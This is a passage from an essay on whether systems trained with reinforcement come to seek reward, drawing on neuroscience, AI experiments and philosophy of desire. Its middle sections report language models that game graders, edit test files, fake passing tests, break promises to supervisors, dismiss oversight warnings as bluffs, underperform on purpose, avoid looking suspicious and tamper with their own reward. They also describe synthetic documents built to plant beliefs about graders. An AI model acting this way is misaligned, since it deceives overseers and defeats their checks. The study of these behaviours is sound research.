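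| Neurons | Neuron's own effect | Typical noise from the others | Trials needed to average the noise down to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 10,001 | 0.25 | 25 | 10,000 |

If an engineer had a formula for the reward, backpropagation would give the 0.25 on every trial without noise. Reinforcement learning usually has no such formula because the reward comes from a game or a test. The system still has to try actions and see what reward follows, and backpropagation then calculates how each weight affected the probability of the action. When a network of 10,001 neurons picks one of two buttons, this leaves one random choice to credit instead of 10,001. But a language model makes a random choice for every word or part of a word and often gets a single reward for the whole answer, so its credit is noisy across those choices, much as a local rule's credit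 is noisy across neurons.

Werfel, Xie and Seung (2004), in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, compared exact gradient descent with two methods that use one shared signal. Node perturbation adds random noise to each neuron's total input, and weight perturbation adds it to each weight. Both then push the weights towards the variations that improved performance. With a small enough learning rate, all three methods learned at the same speed. But exact gradient descent can use larger steps. According to the 2005 journal article of the same title, when each method used its fastest learning rate, node perturbation was slower than exact gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of outputs, and weight perturbation was slower by a further factor equal to the number of inputs. For a network with 100 inputs and ten outputs, node perturbation would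 be 10 times slower than exact gradient descent, and weight perturbation 1,000 times slower.

These factors can exaggerate the problem for brains. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, analysed tasks that extend over time and have only a few independent patterns of input. With M outputs and D such patterns, each update multiplies the average error by

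a = 1 − 2ηα² + η²α⁴(MD + 2)

apart from a small error that never disappears. Here η is the learning rate and α² is the strength of the inputs. The second term is the progress from following the gradient, and the third is mostly damage from noise. The best learning rate is 1/[α²(MD + 2)], which makes a equal to 1 − 1/(MD + 2). With ten outputs and 100 patterns, each update removes about 0.1% of the error. With ten patterns, which Züge and colleagues consider typical of biological inputs, it removes about 1%, however many neurons carry those patterns.

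With enough training, a small network that learns from a shared signal can become almost as accurate as one trained with backpropagation. In *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026), networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. After ten passes through the training images, weight perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy and backpropagation 97.4%. Weight perturbation eventually reached about 97%, but in one case this took the equivalent of 30,000 passes. Networks with five hidden layers did worse, and one collapsed during training. Better methods may narrow the gap. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites a finding that plain node perturbation needs 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation. It then presents a version that learns orders of magnitude faster than plain node perturbation,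 partly because it makes the neurons' activities less correlated.

Local rules also work best over short delays. If an eligibility trace has a time constant of one second, only 0.005% of it remains after ten seconds. An animal can learn over longer delays if a cue in between has already gained value. Backpropagation can be extended through time, but it must then store the state of every neuron at every step, and Mazurek and colleagues note that its gradients can shrink towards zero over long sequences. They also describe an intermediate algorithm, e-prop, which combines eligibility traces with error signals and comes close to the performance of backpropagation through time on tasks such as speech recognition.

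### Reinforcing one neuron or one pattern

The smallest systems that learn from a reward signal contain nothing that could plausibly represent reward. In a 2002 experiment on the sea slug *Aplysia*, researchers stimulated a nerve after each bite a slug took. This nerve contains many dopamine fibres and is normally very active when the animal swallows food. After ten minutes, these slugs bit more often than slugs given the same stimulation at times unrelated to their bites, and they still did a day later. A neuron called B51, which is active when the slug takes in food, had become easier to excite.

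The researchers then removed B51 cells from untrained slugs and kept them alive in a dish. Over ten minutes, they triggered seven bursts in each cell. Some cells received a puff of dopamine immediately after each burst, and others received it 40 seconds later. Only the first group became easier to excite. In one such cell, the current needed to trigger a burst fell from 0.8 to 0.5 nanoamps.

The cell learned from its recent activity and a later chemical signal, although the change affected the whole cell rather than one synapse. The cell had no senses and no choice of actions, so it can't have been seeking dopamine. Learning in the live slug involves more than this neuron. Costa, Baxter and Byrne (2022), in *Neuronal population activity dynamics reveal a low-dimensional signature of operant learning*, found that learning mainly changed when two groups of feeding neurons became active.

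Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence for a neural law of effect*, reinforced a pattern of activity in the motor cortex of mice. They chose two groups of two to four neurons. When the first group became more active and the second less active, a computer played a low tone and, 1.5 seconds later, stimulated the mouse's dopamine neurons with light for two seconds. The opposite pattern produced a high tone and no stimulation. Both patterns were equally common at first. Over four daily sessions, the ten mice whose dopamine neurons responded to light began producing the first pattern more often, while six control mice did not. Only five of the ten reliably preferred it to the opposite pattern. In those five, the neurons that controlled the tone also became more coordinated, but other recorded neurons did not.

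So the dopamine signal helped select a pattern in a handful of cells. The 1.5-second delay is within the window that Yagishita's team measured in the striatum. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that the mice were repeating a particular visible movement or returning to one place. They think the synapses that changed were probably outside the motor cortex, perhaps in the circuits that link it to the striatum.

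But unlike cells in a dish, these mice could hear how close they were to the target, so they may have come to like the low tone and tried to produce it. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* supports this possibility, because dopamine stimulation in that study gave value to a cue, and mice then worked for the cue. The same ambiguity affects the older monkey experiments that *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning* models. The monkeys learned to raise the firing rate of a single cortical neuron for reward, while a signal on a screen showed their progress. Repeating the mouse experiment without tones would help show whether dopamine can reinforce the pattern when the animal has no cue to pursue.

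### The hedonistic neuron

An older idea is that every neuron is a reward seeker. *Training spiking neural networks using reinforcement learning* (2020) traces it to Harry Klopf's 1982 "hedonistic neuron", which adjusts its activity to maximise its own reward. Sebastian Seung later proposed "hedonistic synapses", which release their chemical messenger at random and change the probability of release in response to a global reward. *Reinforcement learning with a network of spiking agents* (2019) describes a network that solved reinforcement learning tasks with each neuron treated as a separate reinforcement learner.

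"Hedonistic" is a reasonable description of how Williams's neuron learns, since the neuron becomes more likely to do what brings reward. But the word fits B51 in its dish fairly well too, so it doesn't imply that a neuron expects reward or looks for other ways to get it. A brain made of such neurons wouldn't have to pursue the signal they share, either. The mice that kept pressing a lever when each press delayed their food presumably had neurons that learned this way, and they lost reward by pressing.

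Klopf conflates the process that adjusts a neuron with the aims of the resulting system. Turner objects to the same conflation when people infer from the textbook definition of reinforcement learning that a trained network wants reward. To find out whether the larger system seeks reward, we have to look at what it can represent and control.

### Reward as something the network can read

The recurrent network in the earlier two-lever example needed a record of past rewards in its input to switch levers while its weights were frozen. An engineer can leave that record out no matter which method trains the weights, but an animal usually gets one by tasting its food.

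Mice seem to use reward in this way. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons with five pulses of light at 25 Hz. Mice would poke their noses into a port to get this stimulation, but in a separate task with ordinary rewards, it did not influence their later choices the way the rewards did. The experimenters concluded that the mice used the rewards as evidence about a hidden feature of the task, such as which option was currently better.

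A reward can change what an animal does next without dopamine changing its synapses. This makes reward-seeking possible, since a system can't respond to rewards it has no information about. But a mouse that uses a drop of water to work out where to find more may still want only the water.

### A network that controls its own third factor

Mazurek and colleagues distinguish between third factors that come from outside a circuit and those that the circuit's own neurons produce. A network that produces its own third factor has some control over what it learns, and one might expect it to reward itself.

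Suppose one neuron adds 0.5 to the broadcast signal whenever it fires. If the synapses that excite it have an eligibility trace of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each firing strengthens them by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, even without a reward event. The neuron then fires more easily and raises the signal more often. This growth stops if another part of the network learns to predict the extra signal and subtracts it. Without this correction, the network has a simple form of wireheading, although it need not represent the signal or plan to obtain it.

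*Backpropamine* (Miconi, Rawal and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that produce a signal controlling when their own connections change. The networks were trained by gradient descent, so a local rule operates inside a network trained by backpropagation. They did better than networks without this control on several tasks, including text prediction, where the networks had millions of parameters. Gradient descent should discourage a network from raising its own signal indiscriminately, because a network that did so would learn useless things and do worse at its task.

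That protection depends on the network being unable to change the measure of success used in the outer training. The danger comes from access to the training signal, whether or not the learning rule is local. If a system trained by backpropagation could write to its own reward, any action that raised the reward would be reinforced, just as happened with the self-rewarding neuron.

### A learner inside the learner

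Training can also produce a second learning process that runs in a network's activity while its weights stay the same. This is the basis of the meta-learning objection to Turner: a model-free method might produce a system that learns and plans for reward even though the method itself does neither.

If only one of two levers gives a reward, and that lever is chosen at random every 100 trials, a network that always presses left gets an average of 50 rewards per 100 trials. A network that tries left first and switches if it gets nothing averages 99.5. Training by either kind of rule would favour the second strategy if the network came across it. If the left lever always gave the reward, always pressing left would do just as well, so the network would gain nothing by responding to the reward.

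*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang et al., 2018) proposes that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to do reinforcement learning of its own. The theory requires a recurrent network that receives its past actions and rewards as input, a dopamine signal that trains the network's weights, and a series of related tasks. In one simulation, a network chose between two levers whose reward probabilities changed each episode. After training, with its weights frozen, the network still explored both levers and settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the problem. When the two probabilities always summed to 1 in training, so that a bad left lever implied a good right one, the network found the better lever faster.

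A one-line rule such as "switch after several failures" explains these results poorly, though it could explain the simpler two-lever network. Wang and colleagues found units that represented the value of the current choice, as neurons in monkeys' prefrontal cortex do. In another task, the network learned faster from each reward when the payoffs changed often, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Its effective learning rate was thousands of times the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

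This network is a reward seeker in the broad sense, because its choices depend on estimates of the reward they will bring. It responds to the reward it receives as an input and does not pursue the training signal, which has no effect once the weights are frozen. If an engineer fed it false reports of reward, its choices would presumably follow them. As with the two-lever network, we can't tell from the task whether it prefers reward to doing the task.

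Ritter, Wang and colleagues later extended the theory in *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes a model-free learner that learns to use and coordinate model-free learning, model-based learning and memories of particular episodes. If that is right, a simple training rule could produce a planner like the one Byrnes describes, and Turner's restriction to model-free methods would exclude less than it seems to.

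The evidence that a local rule could do this is weaker. In the theory, dopamine trains the network, but the simulations used backpropagation. A single broadcast signal with traces lasting a second or two might not be enough to train a memory that has to work across many trials. Networks trained with e-prop have achieved one-shot learning, a related ability, but e-prop gives neurons more specific error signals than a single reward number.

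### How far locality itself matters

Local and non-local learning rules can both produce a system that reads reward, influences its own training signal or learns within a task. Which of these happens depends mainly on the network's inputs and memory, the range of tasks and what the system tries. Locality has two smaller effects, which act in different directions.

Noise makes small advantages hard to learn. In Mallen and Shlegeris's example, a reward seeker passes 100 tests where an honest model passes 97, an advantage of 0.03. If random variation in the learning signal has a typical size of 1, it takes about 1,100 trials to average it down to 0.03, or about 110,000 if the variation is ten times larger. A noisy local rule would therefore tend to build habits that bring large rewards long before it favoured reward-seeking for a slight gain, which supports Turner's view over any realistic lifetime.

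However, some local rules strengthen activity that only predicts reward. Backpropagation gives no credit to a neuron whose activity has no effect on the output. Williams's rule gives it none on average, but rules based on spike timing can give it some. This could make attraction to reward cues more common in animals than in networks trained by backpropagation. It could also strengthen neurons that anticipate reward before their activity has any use.

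Comparing rats with language models can't isolate these effects, because the two differ in almost everything else. For a better test, researchers could train copies of one small recurrent network on the same tasks, some by backpropagation and others with a single broadcast signal, until they performed equally well. They could then let each copy choose between finishing a task and receiving a false report of reward.

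## Do language models trained by reinforcement seek reward?

Developers train language models by backpropagation, so experiments on these models can't show what a local learning rule does. Such experiments can still test the more general claim that training with reward produces systems that seek reward. A language model is a better subject than a rat in one way, because researchers can teach it something false about how its grader works and see whether its behaviour changes.

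### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues did this in their July 2026 study, beginning with choices of programming style that have no right answer. In Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension.

The researchers wanted to give a model the belief that OpenAI's automated graders give higher scores to code with comprehensions. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents describing a world where this is true, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. They then trained the model they were studying to predict this text, much as in pretraining. The documents never show an AI adapting its code to the graders, so the model can't pick up the style by imitation.

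Teaching a single belief was not enough, because a model that learns what graders like may conclude that users like the same thing, and then follow the graders' preference to help users. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted comprehensions.

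The researchers therefore set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops. A second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then write ordinary programs, and the prompt mentions neither preference. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = (comprehension rate if the grader rewards comprehensions) − (comprehension rate if the grader rewards loops)

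If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 50%, the grader gap is 30 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap. The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional EU law that they expected to matter little.

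Percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100, so the researchers mostly compare log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate. In the example, the log-odds are 1.39 for the first copy and 0 for the second. A rise from 95% to 99% is only 4 percentage points, but it increases the log-odds by 1.65, which is more than the difference between the two copies.

The test works much like outcome devaluation in rats, because the model learns about the grader separately, from documents, and nobody rewards it for either style before the test.

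### The gap during o3's training

The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved at different points in the reinforcement training that built up its capabilities, before any safety training. To cover three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, they had to train 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether the grader was set against the users, the leadership or EU law. The researchers put the probability of an increase at practically 1 in all three cases. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more responsive to what anybody wanted.

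The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on a set of longer programming exercises the probability of an increase was only 60 to 81%, depending on the rival. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

The gap may have grown because the late checkpoint was better at recalling the documents. Its written reasoning mentioned them more often, even when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. To test this explanation, they kept only the attempts in which the model recalled a preference correctly and none incorrectly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. However, on the ten tests they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts.

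Even with that check, the models may not have been choosing between two preferences. On the original four tests, their reasoning mentioned the grader's preference far more than anyone else's, which almost never came up. A model that remembers only that graders like single quotation marks may use them because it thinks they are good style, not because it sides with the grader against anyone. The filter does not exclude such a model, because it required recalling only one of the two preferences. However, thinking only about the grader is also part of what we would expect from a reward seeker.

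### Honesty that depends on the grader

Quotation marks are trivial, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment on honesty instead. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

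| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, and the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

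The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed its behavior little. The other copy changed much more, and usually kept its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty. This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward. It is also evidence against the idea that the model's only goal was to finish its tasks.

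In one transcript, which the researchers say they chose as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise and broke it. In this case, at least, the model considered both the leadership's preference and the grading criterion, and acted on the grading criterion.

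### Models that had learned to cheat

To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. For example, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points in the version trained to please the grader. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader instead. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

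Højmark and colleagues ran a more independent check on two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement on coding tasks. The reward depended only on passing tests, and both models learned to edit the test files. The team measured the gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks in these models and in the originals.

| Model | Mean grader gap, original | Mean grader gap, after learning to cheat | Gap against users alone |
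|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points | 29, rising to 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points | 0, rising to 7 |

The gap also rose for Kimi K2.5, although Kimi comes from a Chinese company and a preference of OpenAI's leadership may have little influence on it. The rise was smaller, which fits Redwood Research's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader and not just a set of tricks.

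Another experiment with the same two base models complicates that conclusion. A team working with Redwood Research trained them on varied coding environments in which they could cheat. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before it tried to. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success, so the tests seemed to pass. After training, both models also cheated more in environments they had not trained on.

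The cheating didn't come with wider misalignment. On six tests for behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, scores stayed at about zero, apart from one weakness that Kimi had before training. An Anthropic team found strong misalignment after comparable training in 2025, and nobody knows why the results differ. The Anthropic team had mostly given its model documents about the cheats beforehand, which may have led the model to associate cheating with a bad character. But the model also became misaligned when it learned about the cheats from a prompt instead.

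The cheating also spread less to new environments than one would expect if the models wanted reward in general. They tended to try the first trick they thought of and then stop. In a maze task, they could have found the code that calculated their reward by searching the files. They rarely looked, but when they did, they exploited it. The team's best guess is that the models had learned a set of tricks and had only a weak drive to use them.

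These findings may be compatible. Using a comprehension because graders like it takes no effort, whereas finding a new flaw takes persistence and skill. A grader's preferences could therefore influence a model's choices even if the model is bad at finding flaws. The training also slightly penalised long answers, which may have discouraged exploration. The grader gap is better evidence about what influences a model's choices than about how hard the model will work for reward.

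### A number game

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test of o3's checkpoints. The model gets an instruction to give one kind of number and a stray hint that another kind earns reward. This avoids the question of whether a complicated scenario is real. As capabilities training progressed, the model increasingly followed the hint instead of the instruction.

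The model followed the hint when it used words like "score" or "grade", but not when the label was something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". So the model was not just obeying any odd text in the prompt. The late checkpoint also followed the hint when the researchers wrote it in Brainfuck, a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable, though the model had to decode it step by step in its reasoning.

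The researchers then told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it to do so. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint, even after a warning that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions. In some of these cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

The environment's creators and a commenter disagree about the motive. The commenter argues that a model with a secret long-term goal would not take such obvious bait, so the model probably wants reward for its own sake. One of the creators replies that the model's training so far had not penalized looking misaligned, and that developers would be unlikely to drastically retrain a model over a number game. A model with a secret goal might therefore take the bait too.

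Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else either. Neither test separates reward seekers from the other fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes.

### What written reasoning can and can't show

One way to try to settle the question is to read what the models write before they answer. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of this reasoning, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. "Metagaming" means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story, such as possible hidden tests. It became more common over o3's capabilities training, in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. In some environments it increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

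But a model can reason about its grader without trying to please it. In a test where the model had to submit its answers to a safety board, it reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it started. The models also began to use words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging them. OpenAI's researchers noticed this only after a lot of manual reading. The late checkpoint could consider so many theories about what a test required that its final action was hard to trace to any one of them.

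This adds to the ambiguity Turner pointed out in statements like "to get higher reward". A sentence about reward may express a motive, or it may be one of twenty ideas that the model considers and drops.

Højmark and colleagues found that telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers creates a similar problem. Models shifted towards the stated preference, but the early o3 checkpoint often shifted more than the late one, the opposite of what happened with the documents. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that, though its answer would have looked loyal to users. GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, favoured the grader over users by 40 points when both preferences appeared in the user's message. The gap was −5 points after the researchers added a one-line tag that suggested a hidden task.

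The different results might mean that the late checkpoint was better at recognising tests. Højmark and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because they expected reward-seeking to increase with training. They acknowledge that the in-prompt results do little to distinguish this explanation from the alternative, that the late checkpoint was no more reward-seeking than the early one. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions generally, which would weaken its response to anything in a prompt. The evidence that reward-seeking increased therefore depends heavily on the document method, which the researchers had to adjust many times before it worked reliably.

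### After safety training

All the o3 checkpoints in these experiments came before safety training, so they don't show how the released model behaves. In the number game, the released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint. In other tests from OpenAI's study, the size of the change between the late checkpoint and release varied a great deal. In a test about falsifying a regulator's logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of attempts to 0.7%, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

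In a third test, where the model was told that a high score would stop its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The fall in the log test could mean that the model had learned to be honest, to recognise that kind of test, or to stop writing such thoughts down. OpenAI said it was still working on how to tell which. If a reward seeker correctly guesses that its developers now reward honesty, it behaves as they hope, so safety training has no bad behaviour to correct.

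The original gpt-oss-120b already had a mean grader gap of 33 points, so the gap is not confined to unfinished checkpoints. However, the size of a single gap is weaker evidence than a change in it. If the documents about graders were more believable than those about users, every gap would be too high, but this would not explain why one model's gap grew after more training. The evidence for growth during ordinary training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks.

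### Grader awareness in newer models

Later evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes the model's reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic found that the model's awareness of grading increased during training and was lower in settings that resemble ordinary use. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in the coding environments where cheating was most tempting showed hidden awareness of grading. In 6% of episodes, the model was actively trying to exploit the grader.

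Anthropic looked for hidden awareness of grading in the model's internal activity, so the check didn't rely on what the model wrote. It had used a similar monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

Højmark and colleagues point out that awareness alone doesn't show that a model seeks reward. A student who knows there will be an exam may still care about the subject. But Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader during coding tasks. This changed how the model communicated and lowered its training reward, so the model had been using the representation to score well. The result is some of the best causal evidence from a recent model, but it may not show reward seeking. Graders often check what the task requires, so a model that ignored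 the grader might also lose track of the task.

Other cases involve open cheating. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model hid code in its early submissions to extract information about the tests it would face later.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, gained access to the correct answers for a prediction task but submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". *Section 4b*, an online summary of the model's system card, gives the submitted solution's error as 0.89, when it could have been about 0. The same summary lists two cases in which the model did take a perfect score by hacking the scoring system. A model that wanted only the highest score would have submitted the perfect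 solution here too. This one may have wanted the approval of whoever might check, or to avoid the consequences of getting caught.

### Tampering with the reward

The most direct sign that a model seeks reward would be an attempt to change the reward signal itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to game its reward. It first flattered users about their politics and later altered a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave it a new task in which it could see and edit the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of these, it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model without the earlier training never changed its reward in 100,000 attempts.

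Turner counts this as support, and it is fair evidence that learning to game tasks did not give that model much desire to control its reward. However, the model is now old, and it had never gained anything by editing its reward. Results differ when training rewards tampering. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes four training games with built-in flaws. In one, the model could change a score field, and models learned to manipulate it. Tricks from the games carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent, but in several cases they were harder to remove when learned by reinforcement than when learned by imitating another model.

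Similarly, the animals pursued stimulation of their reward neurons only after they had experienced it. A model that learns to edit a score in one game has a disposition, shaped by reward, to edit that score, but it may not have a more general one.

None of these results meets all of Turner's conditions for a reward optimizer. Such a system must reliably prefer reward over completing the task, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal.

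The late o3 checkpoint comes closest on the first point. It kept its promise in 91% of attempts when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though this meant leaving the task unfinished. But this was only one kind of task, and the model could have had reasons other than reward to keep its promise. The number game sets reward against instructions more clearly, though it is a very narrow test. The model did not tamper with anything in either case.

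Redwood's gpt-oss-120b comes closest to reward tampering, because its dummy program deceived the process that assigned its reward. One could also call this specification gaming, as with the model that overwrote its timer. The model's record in unfamiliar environments casts doubt on whether it would reliably choose reward over the task, and the team did not offer it that choice directly.

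## What counts as wanting reward, and what follows for inner goals

Whether a rat at a lever or a language model with a grader wants reward depends partly on what wanting is. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common assumption in the field, the reward hypothesis, that every goal and purpose can be treated as maximising a reward signal. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that this kind of thinking gives reward two roles, and that it is hard to find anything in people that fills both. The first is to supply the signals that update an agent's values, which requires reward to be simple enough for a brain to produce from birth. The second is to be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

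If reward is the innate signal that food, sex or injury sets off, it can do the updating, but then science and love are only ways of getting more of it, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead achieving what one wants for its own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, it is a plausible thing to aim at. But people learn such goals, and that learning would need its own aim.

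### Three accounts of wanting

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat the reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to get more of. Similarly, the brain uses the signal from the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but the judgement is about the tree, not the retina. Reasoning can also change the estimate of basic value without any new reward. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories.

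The philosopher Timothy Schroeder ties desire more directly to learning. On his theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) states it, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats an example from Schroeder's later work with Nomy Arpaly. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If seeing the smile makes Juan's brain release a positive learning signal, then he wants the smile, or the approval behind it. He need not want the signal or know that it exists. This is close to Turner's view of the pizza evening.

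Schroeder's theory has the odd consequence that a creature could want sunny days without feeling good about them or doing anything to bring them about, as long as representing sunshine drove its learning. Pober objects instead to the theory's timing, using two examples. Marge has never tasted frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but he then finds it far too sweet. Schroeder's theory implies that Marge already wanted frog legs, or at least something they turned out to provide, and that Homer didn't want the chocolate. Pober thinks the reverse is true. Because a desire has to move people before they get what they want, Pober identifies it with the reward that the brain's reward system predicts, which can differ from what the person believes.

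Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, takes seriously the idea that people are reinforcement learning agents. On this view, biology sets a person's reward function in advance, as a designer does for a machine, and learning cannot change it. An agent whose reward function favours cheese over grapes can choose grapes only by accident or out of ignorance. Sripada concludes that such agents are not truly responsible for what they do.

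The reward function that biology fixes may be quite general. In one of Sripada's examples, a child who enjoys athletic displays and time with Dad becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and the team then becomes a source of reward signals. So a fixed reward function can lead to wants that evolution never specified.

Sripada's argument about cheese and grapes applies only to an agent whose value function is accurate. The convergence proofs need much the same condition, and real learners rarely meet it. Byrnes's planner, for example, turns down cocaine while correctly predicting that it would bring a large reward. People also may not have a single reward function. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that they learn values through several systems, which might use different reward functions, and that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of human choice altogether.

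### A habit, a spoiled food and a dopamine lever

The mice kept pressing a lever when each press delayed their food. Schroeder distinguishes habits from desires, because both can move an animal to act. The mice presumably still wanted food, since food would still trigger their learning signal, and their habit worked against that desire. For Sripada, the mice were making a mistake, perhaps because their values were out of date. But Sripada also reports, in *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*, that critics think some routes to action bypass value entirely. If they are right, the mice may not have been pressing the lever to get anything. The same difficulty arises for de Font-Reaulx's claim that every motivational state tracks expected basic value.

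Sripada and de Font-Reaulx can explain more easily than Schroeder why a rat no longer wants a food. On their account, illness can lower the food's value while the reward function stays the same, or it can serve as new evidence about the food's basic value. According to a review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his theory makes the desire for food merely instrumental, because it varies with appetite. The animal wants, for its own sake, to keep its blood sugar, salt and so on at the right levels. A rat that has eaten its fill would then have the same basic desire as before, but the desire would be satisfied. The reviewer doubts that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only to keep these levels right.

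Schroeder's and Pober's accounts also differ on devaluation by illness. Some rats that had fallen ill after drinking sugar water kept performing the first of two actions for it until they tasted it again. Like Homer, they apparently expected a reward that would have disappointed them. Pober can say that they still wanted the sugar water, which fits their behavior. Schroeder has to say that they had already stopped wanting it if the next taste would no longer have produced a positive signal.

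The rat with a lever that stimulates its dopamine neurons is the hardest case. The lever triggers a light that makes the neurons fire directly, so the signal doesn't come from the rat's representation of anything. On Schroeder's theory, the rat gets the learning signal that normally comes with a satisfied desire, but without satisfying one. On Pober's theory, the rats that received light at 50 Hz probably wanted the stimulation, because they went to the correct lever when they heard a sound that predicted it. For Sripada, the rat is doing exactly what it should if its reward function rewards the signal, but it is making a mistake if the function rewards things like food.

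De Font-Reaulx treats the stimulation as misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, which a rational agent can discount once it knows the cause. A rat doesn't know the cause. But people who know how cocaine works can still become addicted to it, so knowing the cause may not be enough to discount the evidence.

De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary temporal-difference learning finds basic value if the reward signal is right on average, but not if it is systematically wrong, as when healthy eating matters but the signal responds to sugar. Suppose a salad has a basic value of 1 and sweets 0.2, but their reward signals are 0.5 and 0.9. A learner that keeps moving its estimates towards the signal will end up with the signal's values, and will choose sweets however long it trains. To choose the salad, it would have to know that sweets inflate the signal and correct for this. A three-factor rule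 doesn't make this correction, so any protection against wireheading has to come from what the agent knows and how it reasons.

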